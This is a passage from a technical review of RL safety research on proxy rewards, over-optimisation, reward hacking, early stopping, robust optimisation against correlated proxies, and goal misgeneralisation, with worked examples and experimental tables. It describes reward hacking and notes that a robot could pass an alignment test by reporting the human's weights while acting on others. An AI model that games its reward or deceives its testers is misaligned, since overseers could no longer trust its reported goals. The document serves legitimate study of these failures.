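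Lower limits on regret need less information than upper limits. One can show that a policy is suboptimal without a model, by running it and a rival in the real system and comparing their returns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then 2,000 independent runs of each policy give average returns that are both within 0.05 of their true values with a probability above 99.9%. If the candidate rewards form a polytope with ten vertices, the same runs can test all ten with a total chance of error below 0.2%. A measured advantage above 0.1 at every vertex then shows that the rival is better under every candidate reward. The rival has to be chosen before the runs, since picking the best of many afterwards would favour lucky ones. Upper limits on regret cannot be established by such a comparison, because an untried action might always lead to something better.

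## Proxy rewards and over-optimisation, 2020 to 2026

A proxy reward is a reward that a designer writes down, or learns from data, in place of the one they intend. Suppose the designer of the two-state example intends r* = (1, 0, 3, 0) but writes r = (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives the same reward for staying in either state. "Always stay" (A) is optimal for this proxy. As before, comparing A with "move once, then stay" (B) shows that A's regret under r* is at least 1/2.

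That proof requires knowing r*. If the designer has only a set of candidates for r*, the least-regret program may still prove that A is suboptimal under all of them. It can't if the proxy is a candidate, because A is optimal under the proxy and its least regret is then zero. Believing that the intended reward is close to the proxy is therefore never enough to prove that a proxy-optimal policy is suboptimal. The designer also needs information that excludes the proxy, such as the judgement that B is clearly better than A.

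Closeness to the proxy can still show which changes to a policy are safe, and most of the methods below use it that way.

### Testing a robot's reward

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short alignment test that a human can give to any robot. The human knows the intended reward, and a robot is exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under that reward from every state. They assume that the intended reward and the robot's own reward are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward.

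Let the features in the example be staying in state 1 and staying in state 2. The human's weights are (1, 3), and the robot's are (w₁, w₂). The human's best policy moves out of state 1 and stays in state 2. The test compares this policy with taking one worse action first and then following it, using the robot's weights:

- in state 1, moving has to beat staying once first, so w₂ > w₁ + w₂/2;
- in state 2, staying has to beat moving out and coming back, so 2w₂ > w₂/2.

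These simplify to w₂ > 2w₁ and w₂ > 0. Each inequality describes a half-space of weights. In general, every pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action in the same state gives one inequality, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones.

If all the inequalities hold, policy iteration started from the human's best policy finds no improvement under the robot's reward, so that policy is optimal for the robot too. Because the inequalities are strict, every action that is suboptimal for the human is also suboptimal for the robot, so a rational robot never takes it. Ng and Russell's inequalities aren't strict, so they don't guarantee this. A robot with weights (1, 2) satisfies them but is indifferent between moving and staying in state 1, so it may stay there forever.

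A robot that optimises the proxy has weights (1, 1) and fails the first inequality. But a robot can fail the test and still behave well. Suppose the human likes two actions equally and dislikes a third, while the robot ranks the first action highest and the second lowest. The robot always picks the first action, which is good, but it fails the test because it ranks the third action above the second.

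With k features, the human can calculate the weights without seeing them, by asking for the robot's reward in at most k suitable states. The human can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. In the example, two such questions are enough for every rational robot: whether it would rather move at once or stay once first, and whether it would rather stay in state 2 or leave and come back.

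Questions about actions alone can't prove exact alignment, because a robot that picks a good action once may pick a different one the next time. Brown and colleagues therefore offer only heuristics for a robot that reveals only its actions. They also tried an approximate alignment test in a driving simulator, where it had to be built from a simulated human's preferences. The best versions classified robots with 100% accuracy, and one of these needed only six questions. In a pilot study with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

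Another theorem shows that two test environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, provided the tester can construct any environment and read the robot's whole policy in it.

The exact test gives a proof about a given robot only if the robot is rational and answers truthfully. A robot that reports the human's weights but acts on different ones would pass. A tester who can inspect the policy and knows the transition probabilities can compute the policy's regret without either assumption, by solving the MDP and evaluating the policy. The advantage of Brown and colleagues' test is that the tester can prepare it once and use it on any number of robots.

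### Why the intended return can fall during training

Over-optimisation means that training keeps raising the proxy return after the intended return has started to fall. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain over-optimisation using the shape of Φ. They model training as steepest ascent, which always moves through Φ in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

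Suppose training in the two-state example starts from a policy that tosses a fair coin in both states, with d = (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8). This point is inside the triangle, so the path can go straight in the proxy's direction, (1, −1, 1, −1). It reaches the midpoint of the edge between A and B. It can't leave the triangle, so it turns and follows the edge to A.

| Point on the path | Proxy return | Intended return |
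|---|---|---|
| Coin toss in both states | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Midpoint of A and B | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| A: always stay | 1 | 1 |

The intended return rises on the first segment and falls on the second. The boundary causes the change, because the two rewards point in similar directions inside the triangle but increase towards opposite ends of the edge.

Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between their projections onto the directions in which one can move within Φ. The projection removes constants and potential shaping, which don't affect the ranking of policies. The proxy's projection is (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2), which has length 1, and its angle to the projection of r* is about 34°. If the angle between two rewards is zero, they rank all policies the same way. If it is below 90°, the first segment from an interior point always raises the intended return. Later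 segments may lower the intended return, and a larger angle makes this more likely.

To measure how often true return drops, the experiments used randomly generated grids, trees and other MDPs with up to 512 states. Each run blended a true reward step by step into an unrelated random one, which gave ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. Agents were then trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. True return dropped in 19.3% of the resulting 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on the choice of proxies and environments, so it doesn't estimate how often carefully designed rewards fail.

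### When to stop

Suppose the designer knows only that the intended reward is within an angle α of the proxy r. Let z be a proposed move from one occupancy measure to another, and let β be the angle between z and the projected proxy. The angle between z and the intended reward is then at most α + β. If this sum is below 90°, the move raises the intended return. The condition β < 90° − α is the same as cos β > sin α, or

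r·z > sin α · ‖r‖ · ‖z‖,

where ‖r‖ is the length of the projected proxy. If the left side is smaller than the right, tilting the proxy away from z by the angle α gives a permitted reward under which the move does harm. So the condition holds exactly when the move helps under every permitted reward, apart from the borderline case of equality.

In the example, the first move raises the proxy return by 1 per unit of length, which passes the test for any α below 90°. The second raises it by 1/4 over a length of 0.61, or 0.41 per unit. This is less than sin 34°, which is about 0.56, so the second move fails and training should stop at the midpoint. If α were below 24°, the second move would pass and training could safely continue to A.

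Along a path of steepest ascent, the gain per unit of length never increases from one segment to the next. If a later segment were steeper, going straight to its end would have been steeper than the segment before it. So once a segment fails the test, all later ones fail too, and stopping before the first failing segment gives the best worst-case return on the path. The pseudocode in Karwowski and colleagues' paper reverses the inequality, but their theorem and its corollary state it correctly.

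Stopping early can also be a mistake. If the designer in the example intended the proxy, stopping at the midpoint gives a return of 3/4 instead of 1. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every drop but on average lost a good deal of true return compared with full training. The table gives the losses for training with an entropy bonus, and a second training method had similar losses.

| Environment | Average loss of true return | Median loss |
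|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Grids with rewards at the goals | 28.8% | 21.1% |
| Grids with a safe path | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44.5% | 44.4% |

Even counting the runs in which it helped, early stopping does worse on average in these environments than maximising the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it when avoiding a drop in true return is essential. They also describe an objective that finds the policy with the best worst-case return in all of Φ, instead of only along one path.

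If the occupancy measures of two policies are known, the inequality proves that one policy is better than the other under every reward within the angle α. The designer has to supply α, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger. In large problems, the occupancy measures are only estimates.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies limits on an agent's capabilities rather than its training time. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the intended reward. But for any amount of information, maximising some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. A designer can't tell from these results whether a particular policy is safe.

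### Staying close to a known policy

Designers often choose a proxy because it works well for familiar behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines proxies relative to a base policy, such as normal driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

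If the base policy in the two-state example is the midpoint of A and B, with frequencies b = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), then the proxy (1, 0, 1, 0) and the intended reward (1, 0, 3, 0) have a correlation of 0.66 when weighted by b. Optimising the proxy leads to A and lowers the intended return from 5/4 to 1, which is reward hacking. If the base is the coin-tossing policy, the same training raises the intended return from 3/4 to 1, so it doesn't count as reward hacking.

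The correlation also depends on how the designer writes the reward. In an earlier example, potential shaping turned r* into (−1/2, 0, 0, −9/2) without changing any policy's regret. Under the midpoint policy, this shaped reward's correlation with the proxy is −0.58. A proxy can therefore count as correlated with one version of the designer's goal and not with an equivalent version, whereas the projected angle is the same for both.

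To prevent reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise distance from the base policy's occupancy measure. People who train language models from human feedback also penalise distance from a base policy, but they usually measure it by changes in action probabilities, and small changes in these can have large effects. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, a base policy might leave state 1 with probability 0.001 at each step and then stay in state 2. Raising that probability to 0.01 changes the action probabilities by less than one percentage point, but it raises the discounted share of time in state 2 from 9% to 50%. A penalty on the occupancy measure takes this larger change into account.

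Their penalty uses the χ² divergence between the policy's occupancy measure d and the base policy's b,

χ² = Σ b(s,a) [d(s,a)/b(s,a) − 1]².

A short calculation shows why. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let c be their correlation. The rescaled proxy equals c times the rescaled true reward, plus √(1−c²) times a remainder u that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Switching from b to d changes the average of u by at most √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If G is the gain in the rescaled proxy, this gives

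true gain ≥ [ G − √(1−c²) √χ² ] / c.

Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximise the term in brackets. The policy can use only state-action pairs that the base policy also uses, because χ² is infinite otherwise.

The bound guarantees an improvement when G/√χ² exceeds √(1−c²). This is the early-stopping condition again, where c is the cosine of the angle and lengths are weighted by how often the base policy visits each pair. Moving from the midpoint to A gives G = 0.58 and χ² = 1, so the bound guarantees an improvement only for correlations above 0.82. At a correlation of 0.66 there is no guarantee, and the intended return falls.

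Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training. Penalising divergence between occupancy measures gave a higher true return than penalising divergence between action probabilities. Performance was also less sensitive to the strength of the χ² penalty than to that of the more common Kullback–Leibler penalty.

If c and χ² are known, the bound proves that a given policy improves on the base policy. In practice, a designer who can't observe the true reward can't measure c, and a neural network has to estimate χ². So the method provides a training objective with a good theoretical justification, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is better than the base policy.

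### Training against the worst correlated reward

The penalty above comes from a bound that holds for every correlated reward but isn't exact. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) work out the exact worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their candidate set contains every reward with a given mean, a given standard deviation and a given correlation c with the proxy, all measured under the base policy. They use the maximin criterion, which selects the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set.

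This time the rescaled true reward equals c times the rescaled proxy, plus √(1−c²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only the remainder. It does the most damage by making the remainder low on the pairs that the new policy visits more often than the base policy does, after subtracting the part of that change that the proxy explains. The result is

worst-case gain = cG − √(1−c²) √(χ² − G²).

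In the example, the base policy visits only three pairs, and only two candidate rewards remain on them, (1, 0, 3), which is the intended reward, and (7/3, 0, 1/3). Moving from the midpoint towards A raises the return under the second reward and lowers it under the first, while moving towards B does the opposite. The base policy is therefore the best worst-case policy.

Liu and colleagues' bound is at least as tight as the earlier one, but both guarantee an improvement over the base policy in the same cases. Squaring and rearranging cG > √(1−c²)√(χ² − G²) gives G² > (1−c²)χ², which is the earlier condition when G is positive. The bounds differ in the size of the gain or loss they guarantee, and therefore in which policy training selects.

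The candidate set isn't convex, so the result that a single rival policy beats a given policy under every candidate reward doesn't apply to it directly. The set's convex hull contains a reward equivalent to the proxy, and the proxy-optimal policy is optimal for that reward. The worst-case gain is still concave in d, so with a small, known model one could maximise it over Φ by convex optimisation. Liu and colleagues work with larger problems and train neural networks.

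State-action pairs that the base policy never visits need separate treatment because the correlation does not constrain their rewards. An adversary could make those rewards arbitrarily low, so a policy that spent even a tiny share of its time on these pairs would have no guarantee.

#### Results of the experiments

Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Laidlaw and colleagues in five simulated settings, with five training runs each. The worst-case figures use the rescaled rewards, so the base policy scores 0 by definition.

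| Setting | True return, Laidlaw and colleagues | True return, Liu and colleagues | Worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63.3 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

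The new method has a better worst case in all five settings, but a lower true return in three of them. One reason may be that Laidlaw and colleagues used the true return to choose the penalty's strength, which a designer normally can't do. Liu and colleagues used the estimated worst case to choose c, and got values from 0.3 to 0.9.

All the worst-case figures are negative, so the training did not guarantee an improvement over the base policy in any setting. By the method's own criterion, every one of these policies is worse than the base policy, which is always available and guarantees 0. The training therefore did not find the best worst-case policy, although it improved the worst case a lot compared with the older method.

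A second version restricts the adversary by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. The resulting policies have worst-case values of 0.20 in the traffic setting and 0.65 in the pandemic setting. When Liu and colleagues let the adversary use the features of the true reward, some of which were missing during training, these values fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

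#### Estimating the occupancy ratios

The calculation needs the ratio d(s,a)/b(s,a) for each state-action pair. Liu and colleagues estimate it by training a neural network to classify which of the two policies a pair came from. The higher the probability the network assigns to the new policy, the higher the ratio.

The accuracy of this network's estimates strongly affects the results. When Liu and colleagues trained the network more thoroughly and otherwise kept the older method, its worst-case result in blood glucose control improved from −27.5 to −8.8. In tomato watering, the share of time spent on pairs that the base policy never visits fell from 0.00025 to 0.00003, and the older method's worst case was slightly better than the new method's (−1.09 compared with −1.37).

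The estimates converge slowly. Liu and colleagues' bound on the average error contains a term that falls with the fourth root of the number of samples, so reducing this term to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data. The worst-case figures also leave out trajectories containing state-action pairs outside the base policy's range, where the adversary has no limits. The network detected no such pairs in the pandemic and glucose settings, but Liu and colleagues say it may have missed them.

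As with the older method, the formula gives a guaranteed lower bound on a given policy's gain if the true reward is in the set and the ratios are exact. With estimated ratios and a guessed correlation, it is a training objective without that guarantee.

### An adversary that chooses environments

A policy can also follow a proxy when the training reward is correct. For example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner may learn to go to that corner, which works in training but fails when the cheese is elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, address it with an adversary that chooses environments, whereas the adversary in Regan and Boutilier's minimax regret chooses rewards.

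A level is one possible environment, and the policy can see which level it is in. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than a stated amount under the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

Their first theorem shows why ordinary training can fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds a policy within ε of the highest average return. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of the training levels, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses at most ε on average. Training may therefore produce such a policy, even if it does badly after deployment, when distinguishing levels are common.

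By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret over all levels is within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε under any mix of levels. Because a policy's actions can depend on the level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so on average over any mix.

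The experiments used three kinds of maze. In two of them, policies trained on randomly drawn levels learned the proxy goal unless about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels in which the policy's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, policies trained with any of these methods learned the true goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method also creates new levels by editing existing ones. When it could use the exact highest return of each level, it was robust in all three mazes even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

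When the highest possible return in a level is not known exactly, the method estimates regret from the best return seen there so far. The policy that achieved this return may not be optimal, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from sampling noise. In the mazes where the mouse collects keys to open chests, high returns rarely happen by chance in distinguishing levels. The estimated regret in these levels was therefore too low, the adversary chose them too rarely, and the method did worse than ordinary training.

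The second theorem applies only to a policy already proven to have low worst-case regret, and training doesn't provide that proof. A value bound in each level would provide it for a given policy if the list of levels is finite and their transition probabilities are known. The method also requires the reward to be correct in every level, including rare ones. If the designer's reward is wrong in the rare levels, the adversary steers training towards them, and the policy learns the wrong reward more thoroughly.
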